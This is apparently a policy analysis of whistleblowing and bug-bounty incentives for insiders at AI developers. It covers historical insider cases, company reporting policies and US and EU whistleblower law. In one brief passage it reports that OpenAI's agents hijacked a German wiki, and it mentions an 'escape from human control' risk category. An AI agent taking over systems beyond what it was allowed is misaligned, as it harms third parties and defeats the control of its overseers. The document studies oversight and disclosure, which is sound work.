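| Retaliation | 57–67% |
| Damage to the whistleblower's career | 43–57% |

A year is fairly quick for wrongdoing of this kind, which typically lasted about three years, but it is slow for AI development. The contractor who found the open checkpoints had eight weeks before the model's release, and within a year the developer might have replaced that model.

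The low figure for financial motives is weak evidence that money matters little, because only four of the 30 used a legal procedure that could have paid them. Most of the others had no award to consider. Money may have been the only motive in one case, that of Harry Markopolos, an outsider who reported Bernard Madoff's Ponzi scheme.

### What famous cases leave out

The sample includes only people who reported something and whose reports eventually worked. Beri and Baker acknowledge this problem.

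A study of famous whistleblowers cannot show whether conscience affects who reports unless it also has data on insiders who stayed silent. Suppose 1,000 insiders discover wrongdoing, 870 of them are troubled by it, and about 3% of both the troubled and the untroubled become famous whistleblowers. A researcher who studies those 30 people will find that 26 of them, or 87%, had a moral motive, although conscience had no effect on who reported. Now suppose that only 200 of the 1,000 are troubled, and that 26 of them report, compared with four of the other 800. The researcher will again find a moral motive in 26 of 30 cases, but a troubled insider is now 26 times as likely to report as an untroubled one.

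The evidence on fear of retaliation has the same problem. At least 13 of the 30 feared it and reported anyway, but anyone who stayed quiet out of fear is missing. Retaliation also makes a case more newsworthy, which probably makes it more likely to appear on a list of notable whistleblowers. An insider who has intended to report for five years but hasn't is also missing, and so doesn't lower the share who reported within a year.

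Beri and Baker collected what they could about colleagues who knew and said nothing, but found too little to publish. Their cases are more useful for showing what happened after people decided to speak. Half of these people first reported inside the organisation, most eventually reported outside it, and at least 40% had doubted that anyone would act on what they said.

### Reselling other people's bug reports

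People who exploit flaws are even harder to sample than people who report them, because those who are never caught don't appear in any record. Two cases in which the person was caught have unusually detailed timelines.

HackerOne runs bug bounties for other companies. Outside hackers send in reports, and HackerOne's staff check them before the customer pays. In 2022, one employee read hackers' reports and then reported the same flaws to the customers, anonymously and outside the platform, to collect bounties.

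The HackerOne employee had access to the reports from April 4 to June 23 and contacted seven customers, according to The Stack. On June 22, a customer complained to HackerOne about "intimidating and suspicious" messages, TechTarget reported. The customer doubted that the overlap was a coincidence, although two researchers do sometimes find the same flaw. HackerOne checked its access logs and found that only one employee had opened every report that customers suspected had been reused, according to Security Affairs. HackerOne cut off the employee's access within a day and dismissed them on June 30. In its incident report, quoted in Slashdot's *How Bug Bounty Platform HackerOne Handled Its Own 'Internal Threat' Actor*, the company said it would consult its lawyers about a criminal referral.

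The employee made a modest gain, collecting bounties for a handful of the reports, and HackerOne believed that nobody had used the flaws in an attack, according to Malwarebytes' *HackerOne insider fired for trying to claim other people's bounties* (2022). Because other people had found the flaws, the employee would have earned only a salary by staying honest. A bounty for staff would not have made honesty more attractive in this case.

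Delaying payment might have stopped the scheme. If the customers had paid bounties for reports sent from outside the platform only after HackerOne had checked for an earlier report, the employee would have earned nothing and run a much higher risk of discovery. Honest researchers would have waited a few more days for their money. Paying a small part immediately and the rest after the check would give most of the same protection.

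An AI developer that encourages staff to report flaws will accumulate a list of unfixed flaws, which someone has to read. That person shouldn't be able to claim bounties, and the developer should log every report they open.

### Selling an employer's exploits

Peter Williams had far more to lose than the HackerOne employee. He was an executive at Trenchant, the part of the defence contractor L3Harris that finds unknown flaws in software and sells Western governments tools for exploiting them. Over more than three years, he stole parts of eight such tools and sold them to Operation Zero, a Russian broker whose clients include the Russian government. Zero Day's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything* reconstructs the sequence of events from court documents and other sources.

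| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2022 | Williams contacts the broker and agrees a price of $240,000 for the first item |
| September 2023 | The broker announces higher prices for some phone exploits, up to $20 million |
| November 2023 | He agrees to sell the second item for $2 million |
| October 2024 | Trenchant makes him general manager, and the FBI warns it that some of its code has reached a foreign broker |
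| About February 2025 | He suspends a developer whom Trenchant suspects of the theft, and the company later dismisses the man |
| June 2025 | He agrees to sell the eighth item for $500,000 |
| July 2, 2025 | FBI agents interview him |
| August 6, 2025 | The agents confront him with the evidence and he confesses |
| February 24, 2026 | A judge sentences him to 87 months in prison |

The contracts were worth up to $4 million, of which he received $1.3 million, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Columbia's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. Over the same period he earned more than $2.25 million from Trenchant, including over $775,000 in 2024. He admitted that the thefts cost the company $35 million, according to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*, so he received less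 than four cents for every dollar the company lost. The court took the $1.3 million and his house, and later raised the compensation he owes to $11.3 million, Zero Day reports.

A bounty probably could not have competed. The tools belonged to Trenchant, so Williams had no right to report the underlying flaws to the software's makers, and doing so would have made the tools worthless. The price of the second item was also eight times Google's record $250,000 bounty for a Chrome exploit. A higher salary seems unlikely to have helped either. Prosecutors said he wanted a more luxurious life, but his lawyer and family described depression, exhaustion and money worries, and someone in that state might have needed leave more than a raise.

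He does seem to have responded to how much buyers would pay. Prosecutors said he chose Operation Zero because it paid the most, and he made the $2 million deal two months after it raised its rates, although the timing could be a coincidence.

Williams accepted delayed payments, which in theory should deter a thief with present bias. For the eighth item he was to get $300,000 in June and two later instalments of $100,000 each, and other contracts promised further payments if he kept the tools working. He had collected only about a third of the promised total when the FBI stopped him. The instalments gave him a reason to keep dealing with the broker, and the first payments were large enough to be tempting by themselves.

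The FBI caught him 40 months after the first sale, and whether he expected to be caught probably mattered more than any of the sums on offer. At his 2024 pay, 87 months in prison costs him about $5.6 million in lost earnings, and he also forfeited the $1.3 million. If he had known about these losses in advance and cared only about money, selling would have made sense only if he put his chance of getting caught below 19%, or below 27% with a β of 0.7. The true threshold is lower, because he also lost his career and owes compensation.

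But by the summer of 2025 he had strong reason to think the chance was higher than that. He sent the broker the last item only days before he met the FBI, and he continued his dealings after the interview. Better detection evidently no longer deterred him by then, so it would have had to deter him before the first sale.

If the contractor's imaginary buyer offered $240,000, the price of that first sale, instead of $50,000, and she still faced a 30% chance of a punishment equivalent to losing $200,000, selling would be worth $180,000 to her even without present bias. Reporting costs her $10,000, so it would be the better choice only if the bounty were more than $190,000. OpenAI's top bounty is $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses. But if she expected the punishment to be equivalent to losing $5.6 million, a 30% chance of getting caught would outweigh the buyer's offer even without a bounty.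 A developer can probably protect its checkpoints more cheaply by convincing staff that it would notice a theft than by trying to outbid a buyer.

Trenchant's own investigation could hardly have caught Williams, because he supervised it. A colleague who reported him internally would have been reporting to him. A reward would have been useful only if it came with a way to bypass Trenchant's management, such as a tip to the FBI or the parent company.

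The data workers who got hold of an Anthropic API key in 2026 gained far less, only a few weeks' use of models they weren't supposed to reach, so money might have worked better with them than with Williams. To someone who rates answers for an outside vendor, a bounty of a few thousand dollars could easily be worth more than a few weeks with a better model. It might also have tempted a co-worker who knew about the key to report it. But the workers would have to know they could claim the bounty and trust the vendor not to fire them for having looked.

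### An incident that stayed inside the company

OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki in 2026, and the company reportedly knew for months without disclosing it (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*). Independent researchers eventually made the incident public. OpenAI has since conceded that it needs clearer standards for disclosing such incidents.

Some staff must have known during those months. They may have pressed for disclosure privately, or assumed that somebody else was handling it. Either way, a bounty from OpenAI would have changed nothing, because the company already had the information. A public authority might have prompted a report by paying a fixed sum for evidence of an undisclosed incident, rather than a share of a penalty that might never have been imposed. If only the first report earned the money, an insider would also have had a reason to hurry,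 because the researchers could report first, as they did.

### Equity or the right to speak

Daniel Kokotajlo worked on AI governance at OpenAI and left in April 2024. The company's standard exit papers included a promise not to criticise OpenAI, and people who refused to sign risked losing equity that had already vested. Kokotajlo refused, although he told The New York Times that his equity was worth about $1.7 million, most of what he owned.

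OpenAI dropped the condition in May, after the news site Vox reported on it, and said it had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Kokotajlo couldn't have known in April that this would happen.

He told Fortune (2024) that his concerns began before November 2023, when OpenAI's board briefly dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. He therefore had doubts for at least five months before he resigned. He also described a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on the risks of advanced AI. In June 2024 he joined current and former employees of AI companies in publishing the open letter on the right to warn, which VentureBeat reprinted. OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a safety committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). Fortune reported that he later joined other former employees in opposing the company's restructuring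 plan.

Only a very large award would have offset what he stood to lose. An award of $140,000, which Dey and her co-authors estimate an average False Claims Act whistleblower can expect, would have covered about 8% of his equity. He probably couldn't have claimed an award anyway, because his complaints were about the company's priorities and readiness, for which no authority collects penalties. OpenAI could remove the obstacle at no expense by promising that nobody would lose vested equity for speaking.

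If OpenAI had made that promise when he joined, he might have spoken publicly sooner after leaving, or left sooner. But it wouldn't have protected his job or his unvested equity. An employee who expects to be pushed out for speaking has a reason to wait for the next vesting date, whatever happens to her vested equity.

In a similar case at Anthropic two years later, Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced his resignation on September 8, 2026, saying that the two companies cared more about beating their rivals than about safety. Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that he gave up his equity to leave.

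Coxon and Kokotajlo both risked a great deal of money to speak, so a slightly larger reward is unlikely to have mattered to either. But like Beri and Baker's sample, they don't represent all insiders, so their cases don't show that money has little influence on AI researchers. These cases exclude anyone who took the equity and kept quiet, and $1.7 million may have been decisive for some of those people.

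### A memo about model security

Kokotajlo and Coxon gave general warnings. Leopold Aschenbrenner, another OpenAI researcher, raised a security concern more like the contractor's open checkpoints. By his own account, as summarised in thezvi's *OpenAI #8*, he wrote a memo saying that OpenAI needed to better protect its model weights and technical secrets from foreign spies. After a major security incident, he sent the memo to the board. HR then gave him an official warning for sharing it.

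OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner in 2024. He says the main official reason was that he had leaked a document by sharing it with outside researchers about six months earlier. He says someone also told him that the memo was why he was dismissed rather than warned. OpenAI has said the concerns he raised did not lead to his departure.

A bounty wouldn't have made him report any earlier, since he wrote the first version of his warning without one, but it might have affected what happened next. A company that pays for a report has accepted in writing that the report was legitimate, and would find it awkward to treat the same report as misconduct a few months later. Even a token payment would have this effect if it came quickly.

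### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in another case involving information shared with outsiders. The Wall Street Journal reported the dismissals on October 1. The researchers published a letter on October 8, and OpenAI answered it the next day.

On October 1, OpenAI said the researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". It later told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct involving multiple violations, and it didn't connect the dismissals with METR or the Hugging Face break-in (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). In its October 9 statement, it cited a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers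 in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The company has not published the details of the alleged misconduct.

*OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, gives a different account of each case. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, which the company had asked to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He says OpenAI told him verbally, but not in writing, that it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR. He replies that talking to METR was his job, and that the company was still developing its rules for such investigations while he worked on this one.

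Balesni had been working with other companies on a commitment to keep models' reasoning readable enough to monitor. He says board members and senior executives knew about this work and that he removed sensitive details before sharing anything. All three deny leaking information to The Information for an article about OpenAI's Astra model.

Wang's account resembles the contractor's situation most closely. OpenAI had given her access to an executive's email to help with recruiting. When she no longer needed the access, she asked IT to remove it, but IT didn't, and the executive's messages kept appearing in her inbox among her own. She says she opened a sensitive one by accident, told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to fix the problem. According to her, OpenAI cited her access to that email as the reason for dismissing her.

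If Wang's account is accurate, she found an access fault, reported it twice, and lost her job for it. OpenAI may have evidence that she has left out, and outsiders can't determine whether she is right. But no plausible bounty would have compensated her for losing her job. She would have needed something like the dated slip that NASA returns to pilots, with a promise that OpenAI wouldn't punish her for anything she had reported promptly. The slip would also protect the company by showing whether she had come forward within minutes.

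Korbak needed a clear rule about what he could tell METR, and he and his co-authors ask OpenAI to set one out. The law probably wouldn't have helped him, because it doesn't protect disclosures to private outside groups, according to Charlie Bullock of LawAI, whom Nolan quotes.

Critics see the dismissals as part of a larger pattern. In the opinion article *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch and two co-authors (2026) point out that Altman had publicly endorsed giving independent evaluators the same access as an employee on September 12, less than three weeks before the dismissals. OpenAI's supporters could reply that inviting evaluators in doesn't entitle each employee to decide what the evaluators see. They could both be right. OpenAI may have had good grounds for the dismissals and still have frightened the people who remained.

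That fear matters for early disclosure even if it is mistaken, because insiders act on the risk they perceive. Suppose an engineer would lose $1 million in pay and equity if OpenAI dismissed her. If the news from October raises her estimate of that risk from 1% to 3% per report, her expected cost of reporting rises by $20,000, as much as the entire bounty in the contractor's example. OpenAI could raise its bounties to compensate, though it would probably be cheaper to explain what the three researchers did wrong.

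An engineer who thinks a report could end her career may doubt that she will still be an employee when the developer confirms the flaw and pays the bounty. If she would forfeit the bounty by leaving, it is worth less to her the longer confirmation takes, and least if the report embarrasses someone who could dismiss her. A developer could remove this risk by stating in its rules that it pays for valid reports even if the person who sent them has left.

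## What AI developers and the law offer insiders now

An insider who reports a flaw to a large AI developer today will probably earn nothing for it. She can often report anonymously, and the developer has usually promised not to punish her. The kind of flaw, where she works and who employs her determine whether anyone must respond by a certain date and whether a court would help her if the developer broke its promise.

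### Reporting policies

Few of the large developers have published their whistleblowing policies. OpenAI published its policy in 2024, after the dispute over its exit agreements, and Anthropic followed more than a year later. Google DeepMind, xAI, Meta and Mistral have published nothing or only fragments, according to AIWI, a non-profit that supports AI whistleblowers and campaigns for companies to publish these policies. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reported that one company, which it did not name, answered the campaign with a cease-and-desist letter.

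OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy, revised in January (OpenAI, 2026), covers employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who provides services to the company. They can report to a manager, HR, the legal team or compliance, or use an anonymous "Integrity Line" through which the company can ask them questions without learning who they are. OpenAI then handles the report differently depending on whether it treats it as misconduct or as an AI safety concern.

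| | Misconduct | AI safety concern |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Breaches of law or company policy | Risks of harm from OpenAI's models and products |
| Suggested first step | Any of the channels | Ordinary discussion at work |
| Acknowledgement | Within 2 business days | No deadline |
| News of progress | Within 30 days, barring special circumstances | When the review is over |
| Aim | To establish whether someone broke a rule | To check that the right people are deciding with enough information |

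The deadlines therefore apply to wrongdoing but not to dangerous models, although a dangerous model may be more urgent. OpenAI's reason is that safety concerns involve judgement and often need expert discussion. That is fair for a dispute over how to test a model, but less so for a safeguard that someone has switched off by mistake.

If the contractor who found the open checkpoints worked for OpenAI, her report would not fit either category well. The checkpoints may have been left open without any misconduct, but her own access to them may count as misconduct, because the policy lists improper system access as an example. OpenAI promises not to retaliate against her for raising a concern, but it doesn't promise to overlook a breach she reveals by reporting. If OpenAI handled hers as a misconduct report, she might get the first update on day 30 of the 56 days she had before the release.

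OpenAI also asks contractors and other outside workers to report misconduct to their own employer first, unless it involves OpenAI's employees or is an emergency. A data worker would then report to a vendor that may fear losing its contract with OpenAI, and the vendor decides what to pass on.

Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* describes three channels for staff: an emergency system for incidents that involve harmful uses of the company's services, a forum for suggesting safety improvements, and an anonymous channel for reporting possible violations of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's published safety framework. The emergency system is probably the fastest way to report a failed safeguard. A permissions fault discovered before anyone has misused it doesn't clearly fit any of the three.

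Developers differ in how they treat contractors. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), one developer said it gave former employees and contractors fewer reporting channels and less protection from retaliation than current staff. Another said it limited only the channels, because a contractor has no HR representative to talk to. Four developers later said their policies protect people who report in good faith without being certain, according to the institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025). An insider who is only half sure of a flaw needs that assurance, though these are the companies' own descriptions of their policies.

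An insider may not be able to enforce protections in a developer's internal policy. AIWI warns that internal policies create no legal rights unless they say so explicitly and the employment contract doesn't disclaim them. American technology companies also normally keep the right to dismiss staff at will. AIWI cites research by Kohn and others that people who reported internally account for over 90% of retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. This doesn't show that internal reports are more dangerous than external ones, because many whistleblowers speak to someone at work first, and an employer can't retaliate against a person it doesn't know about.

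### No payment for staff

OpenAI's policy encourages people to raise concerns early but offers no payment. Staff usually can't earn money through bounty programmes either, and some software companies also bar people who have recently left. Microsoft's terms have long excluded employees, and contractors with access to its corporate network, until six months after they stop working there.

Without such a period, an insider could resign and claim a bounty within days. A six-month exclusion still lets her claim it if she waits and nobody else finds the flaw first. At the 10% weekly pre-emption risk assumed for the contractor, she would have only about a 6% chance of being first. But if others find just 20% of such flaws in a year, which is one estimate for ordinary software, her chance is close to 90%. In that case, the exclusion delays her report but leaves her most of the expected reward. A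 developer could prevent this by refusing bounties for anything a person learned while working there, and paying a smaller reward to those who report it before they leave.

An insider who tries to negotiate payment for a report takes a risk. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* forbids researchers to demand payment as a condition of disclosing a vulnerability. A contractor who offered to describe the open checkpoints for $20,000 could easily look like an extortionist, even if she only wanted what an outsider would get.

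### What staff know about the channels

A reporting channel can't get staff to report earlier if they don't know it exists. Most insiders AIWI surveyed at leading developers didn't know whether their company had an internal whistleblowing policy, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*. About half also doubted they could tell whether something they had seen was a serious cause for concern.

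These figures come from people willing to answer questions from a whistleblower-support group, who may not be representative of staff in general. The figures could be biased in either direction. These respondents may distrust their employers more than most staff do, but they have probably also thought more about how to report, in which case their colleagues know even less about it.

AIWI's interviews, described in *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies*, suggest why the ignorance persists. One insider said of the procedures that "it feels uncomfortable to inquire about them directly". Asking how to report a problem alerts the company that there may be one. If the policy is published, an employee can read it at home without asking. Another insider expected subtle consequences, rather than dismissal, for using the official channels. Such consequences are hard to prove, and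 OpenAI's definition of retaliation excludes "honest feedback or performance management".

AIWI and Coventry University were still collecting answers to a larger survey in June 2026. They are asking employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta about concerns they could raise, how they judge them and what stops them from speaking. Because the survey is anonymous, AIWI filters out impostors with questions that only someone inside these companies should be able to answer. The survey is open to employees, which again leaves out the data workers. It would be more useful for studying early disclosure if it included a question about how long people had waited between noticing a problem and telling someone.

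Insiders who are unsure whether a flaw is serious need different help from those who are afraid to report it. AIWI's Third Opinion service lets them ask independent experts questions anonymously and without revealing confidential information. This reduces the chance of an embarrassing mistake, but it adds a step before the report. Insiders would get the same answer sooner from a security team that welcomed two-line notes.

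### State and European law

Most developers of the most advanced models are headquartered in California. The state's general whistleblower law protects employees who report a violation of any law or regulation to the government or within the company. The law does not protect someone who reports a serious danger that breaks no law, as LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* points out.

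California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, partly closes this gap. It protects employees responsible for assessing or managing risk if they reasonably believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. This threshold is high, because the model must be able to contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, through one of several listed pathways (Ganz and Koch, 2026, *AI Whistleblowing Law*). *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) gives the pathways as weapons of mass destruction, autonomous cyberattacks, serious crimes that an AI commits by itself, and escape from human control.

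SB 53 helps more people by making some breaches of procedure illegal. Every large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it, or face a fine of up to $1 million per violation. If an engineer in California sees a colleague skip a test that the framework requires, she can report it under the general law even if her job has nothing to do with risk. Before 2026 she might have had no protection. But the developer writes the framework, so it can reduce both its exposure to fines and its staff's protection by promising less.

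The table compares the main protections. It includes the general whistleblower laws of New York and Illinois because these apply to AI staff too.

| Law | Contractors | Lawful but dangerous conduct | Deadline for a response |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | No | Only for catastrophic risks, and only for risk staff | Monthly updates, from large developers |
| New York's general law | Yes | Yes, if the danger is substantial and specific | None |
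| Illinois's general law | Employees only | Yes, if the danger is substantial and specific | None |
| EU Whistleblowing Directive | Yes | Generally no | 7 days to acknowledge, 3 months to give feedback |
| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill) | Yes | Yes, with a condition | None |

None of these laws pays an award.

SB 53 does not protect the contractor, because it covers employees only. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments to the bill narrowed who was eligible. Even if the developer employed her, the act might not protect her, because she schedules computing jobs and doesn't manage risk. The open checkpoints might still break the law, since the framework must describe how the developer prevents people inside and outside the company from taking unreleased weights. In that case, the general law would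 protect an employee who reported them but might not protect the contractor who found them.

SB 53 requires large developers to give the staff it covers an anonymous internal reporting channel and to send monthly updates to anyone who uses it on the investigation and any action taken. Someone who reported eight weeks before a release would get at least one update before it. But the developer only has to report its progress, so it can say every month that it is still investigating.

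New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state, while California allows 15 days. Both deadlines apply to companies and cover incidents. In California, unauthorised access to model weights counts only if it leads to death or injury, so open checkpoints that nobody has misused do not trigger the 15-day deadline. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, will require annual independent audits of the largest developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. An audit could give insiders a reason to report a flaw sooner, because the auditor might find it first.

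The EU's Whistleblowing Directive sets the strongest deadlines. It covers employees, former employees, contractors, subcontractors and suppliers' staff, and since August 2026 it has applied to breaches of the EU's AI Act. Kodama and Chen note that it protects only people whose contracts fall under EU law, so an engineer in San Francisco gains little even if her company sells its models in Europe. Its three-month deadline is also longer than the contractor had. Companies that signed the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have promised not to retaliate against anyone who tells the authorities about systemic risks, whether or not a law has been broken.

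Confidentiality is a separate obstacle. OpenAI (2026) still forbids current and former staff to reveal trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures. Federal law gives immunity to someone who reveals a trade secret in confidence to the government or a lawyer, but only if the purpose is to report a suspected violation of law. An engineer who wants to warn an agency about a danger that breaks no law therefore has to work out how much she can safely say, and probably needs to hire a lawyer. This delays her report even if she wants to make it immediately.

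Legal deadlines can give insiders a reason to delay reporting. A California law, SB 497, presumes retaliation if an employer punishes an employee within 90 days of certain protected reports, unless the employer shows otherwise. An employee who expects layoffs next month therefore has a reason to report now, but one who expects them in six months does better to wait at least three months, because the presumption from a report made today would have expired by then. The false reports in the experiment by Mechtenberg and her co-authors came largely from people who wanted this kind of protection. A presumption that lasted a year would weaken the incentive to wait, though it would also protect more doubtful reports.

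### The federal bill

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would give insiders the same protection in every state. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025 with support from both parties, and it was still before Congress in August 2026. That month, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) urged Congress to strengthen it.

The bill suits the contractor much better than SB 53 does. It would cover independent contractors and protect reports of security vulnerabilities that could let someone steal model weights or technical secrets, whether or not the developer has broken a law. It would also stop companies from using contracts to take these rights away. Bullock and Arnold (2025) describe the bill as minimally burdensome in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, since it only requires companies not to retaliate. This also means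 it sets no deadline for companies to answer reports.

The bill protects reports about dangerous models less than reports about stolen weights. It covers a report about a danger to public safety, public health or national security only if the report concerns the company's "failure to appropriately respond" to that danger. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, want Congress to delete this condition. They argue that an insider would have to prove both that the danger existed and that the response was inadequate, and that a company could use even a cosmetic response as a defence.

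The condition also discourages early disclosure. An insider who reports a danger on the day she finds it can't point to a failed response, because nobody has had a chance to respond. Her case gets stronger the longer the company does nothing, so a cautious lawyer might advise her to tell a manager, keep a record and wait before going to an agency. Courts could read the condition more generously, but nobody will know until they have decided some cases.

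Outside evaluators would remain exposed, because the developer neither employs them nor contracts with them personally. A researcher at an organisation such as METR would be in this position if she reported that a developer had misreported a test. Gitau and colleagues propose covering everyone who has access to an unreleased system under a written agreement. In some states, a developer can also argue that testers on its own staff who report flaws are only doing their jobs and not blowing the whistle. California's general whistleblower law rules this argument out.

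Under the bill, an insider who loses her job could win reinstatement and double back pay. She would only have to show that her report contributed to the dismissal, which matters because employers rarely admit the connection. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it dismissed her for sex discrimination against a male colleague. She denies this, and outsiders have no good way to tell who is right.

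Many AI staff in the United States depend on their employer for a visa. If they are fired for reporting, they may have to leave the country before their case is decided, and winning it later would be little use to them. The bill does not remove this threat. Ganz and Koch recommend letting such workers stay temporarily if there is reasonable cause to believe their claim. For them, a visa guarantee could be worth more than any plausible bounty.

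### A share of a penalty

Protection limits what an insider loses by reporting but gives her no reason to report now rather than next month. Coventry University's *AI whistleblowers* calls for financial incentives to offset the career risk. Beri and Baker recommend a government office for the whole AI industry that would pay whistleblowers a percentage of the sanctions it collected, perhaps similar to the 10 to 30% that the securities and commodity regulators pay. The office would also accept anonymous tips and advise people who are unsure whether they have seen a violation.

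Under present law, the awards would be modest. SB 53 limits fines to $1 million per violation, so an award of 10 to 30% of the fine would be at most $300,000, and only for the most severe violations. Ganz and Koch put the median pay of an Anthropic engineer at about $557,000 a year, based on self-reported figures. The largest possible award for one violation would therefore equal about six and a half months of that engineer's pay, though it might be life-changing for a data worker.

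The SEC pays whistleblower awards only when sanctions exceed $1 million. The penalty for a single violation of SB 53 cannot exceed that amount, so an AI programme with the same threshold could not pay an award for one violation. It would need a much lower threshold, or none.

The larger difficulty is that many dangerous flaws break no law, so there is no penalty to share. How Beri and Baker's proposal would work depends on the kind of flaw:

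| Flaw | Is there likely to be a penalty? |
|---|---|
| Open checkpoints, before any theft | Only if the developer broke a promise in its framework or another law |
| A model that gives dangerous help despite its safeguards | Usually not, if the developer followed its framework |
| A required safety test that nobody ran | Yes, up to $1 million under SB 53 |
| False public statements about catastrophic risk | Yes, up to $1 million under SB 53 |

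The proposal works best for breaches of procedure, which bug bounties don't cover, and worst for dangerous model behaviour. Raising the insider's percentage wouldn't help with such behaviour because there is no fine to share, and raising the fines would help only with conduct that is already illegal.

A legislature could address this by making more conduct illegal. For example, it could require developers to fix known vulnerabilities within a set time, fine those that ignored a report, and give the insider who sent it a share of the fine. But the insider would then earn more if the developer ignored the report than if it fixed the flaw. An award for the first report, whether or not a penalty followed, would avoid that problem. It would need a public budget or a levy on developers, and someone with technical knowledge to decide which flaws deserved payment. Ganz and Koch already recommend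 that agencies receiving AI disclosures have such expertise available.

A fixed award could also be too generous to people whose job is to find flaws. The public doesn't need to pay a tester who finds ten dangerous behaviours a week in an unfinished model. One answer is to pay only if the insider has told the developer about the flaw and the developer has neither fixed it nor explained its decision within, say, two weeks. This sets a deadline for the developer, which most of the laws above don't. The two weeks start when the insider reports internally, so she gains by reporting early. She could still earn more if the developer failed to act, but she could do little to cause that.

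### Equity and exit terms

Equity is a large part of what an insider can lose. It makes up between 44% and 57% of an Anthropic engineer's pay, according to the same self-reported figures. Companies normally hand it over in instalments, and anyone who leaves or loses their job forfeits the instalments that have not vested.

Suppose an engineer receives $280,000 of equity a year, vesting in quarterly instalments of $70,000, and has three years left to vest. If she thinks a report carries a 3% chance of dismissal, reporting today costs her an expected $25,200 in equity. Reporting after the next vesting date costs her $23,100. Waiting saves her only $2,100, and even a little concern about the harm could outweigh that. The equity therefore gives her a much stronger reason not to report at all than to wait a quarter. If the company regularly gives her new grants, the amount at risk never falls,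 and she faces the same choice every quarter.

Vesting dates matter more to insiders who see a high risk of being dismissed for reporting. At a 50% chance of dismissal, waiting for the next instalment of equity is worth $35,000. New staff may have an even stronger reason to wait if their first year's equity vests all at once. An engineer in her eleventh month would then risk $280,000 by reporting a few weeks before the vesting date.

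Restrictions on selling shares may delay reports more than vesting does. Staff at a private company can usually sell only when the company arranges a sale, and staff at a newly listed one often have to wait several months. Suppose the engineer can sell $1 million of shares in two months and thinks news of the flaw would lower the price by 2%. Waiting to report it until after the sale would save her $20,000, so she has a reason to delay even if nobody threatens her. This applies only to flaws that would become public and worry investors. A quiet report about the open checkpoints wouldn't move the price. Selling while she knows about a serious hidden flaw may also be illegal, though most managers in the stock-option survey by Scheetz and her co-authors said they would sell in a similar position.

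Evidence from other industries suggests that companies may benefit from granting employees stock options. In *Rank and File Employees and the Discovery of Misreporting* (2016), Andrew Call, Simi Kedia and Shivaram Rajgopal found that companies granted ordinary staff more options while misreporting their accounts. Among these companies, those that granted more options were less likely to face whistleblower allegations.

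The pattern fits the idea that stock options discourage staff from reporting, but it doesn't prove that managers granted them for that purpose. Inflating profits also inflates the share price, which makes options an attractive way to pay people, and a company short of cash might both inflate its profits and grant more options. Staff with options may also have been happier, and so less inclined to report.

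The finding applies only partly to AI developers. Accounting fraud directly inflates the share price, so an employee with options knows that exposing it will cost her money. A flaw in a model may not affect the price, and fixing it early could protect the shares. AI developers also pay nearly all their technical staff heavily in equity, and nobody has shown that they grant more when they have something to hide. The study is most relevant to secrets that would lower a company's value if exposed, such as a misreported safety test before a share sale. In those cases, the large sums at stake could make the effect stronger than in the companies that Call and his co-authors studied.

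Exit terms can extend the problem to shares an employee already owns. The exit papers that Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign gave anyone planning to speak out a reason to stay quiet until they had sold their shares. OpenAI has since released most former employees from their promise not to criticise it. According to AIWI, Anthropic also removed such terms from its standard agreements and said it wouldn't enforce existing ones against people who raise safety concerns. The federal bill would make contract terms that waive its protections unenforceable, but it covers reports to the government or within the company, not public criticism.

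The bill leaves it unclear whether an insider could recover the unvested equity she lost. Gitau and colleagues call the case law unsettled, while Ganz and Koch think recovery is likely but want it written into the law. An engineer on $557,000 who is out of work for a year and wins her case would receive about $1.1 million in double back pay if it includes equity, but $480,000 to $620,000 if it covers only the rest of her pay. The smaller amount would roughly replace what she lost and leave nothing for the years of future grants. A developer could settle the question for its own staff without waiting for Congress by promising that equity will keep vesting while it investigates a report and any retaliation claim that follows.
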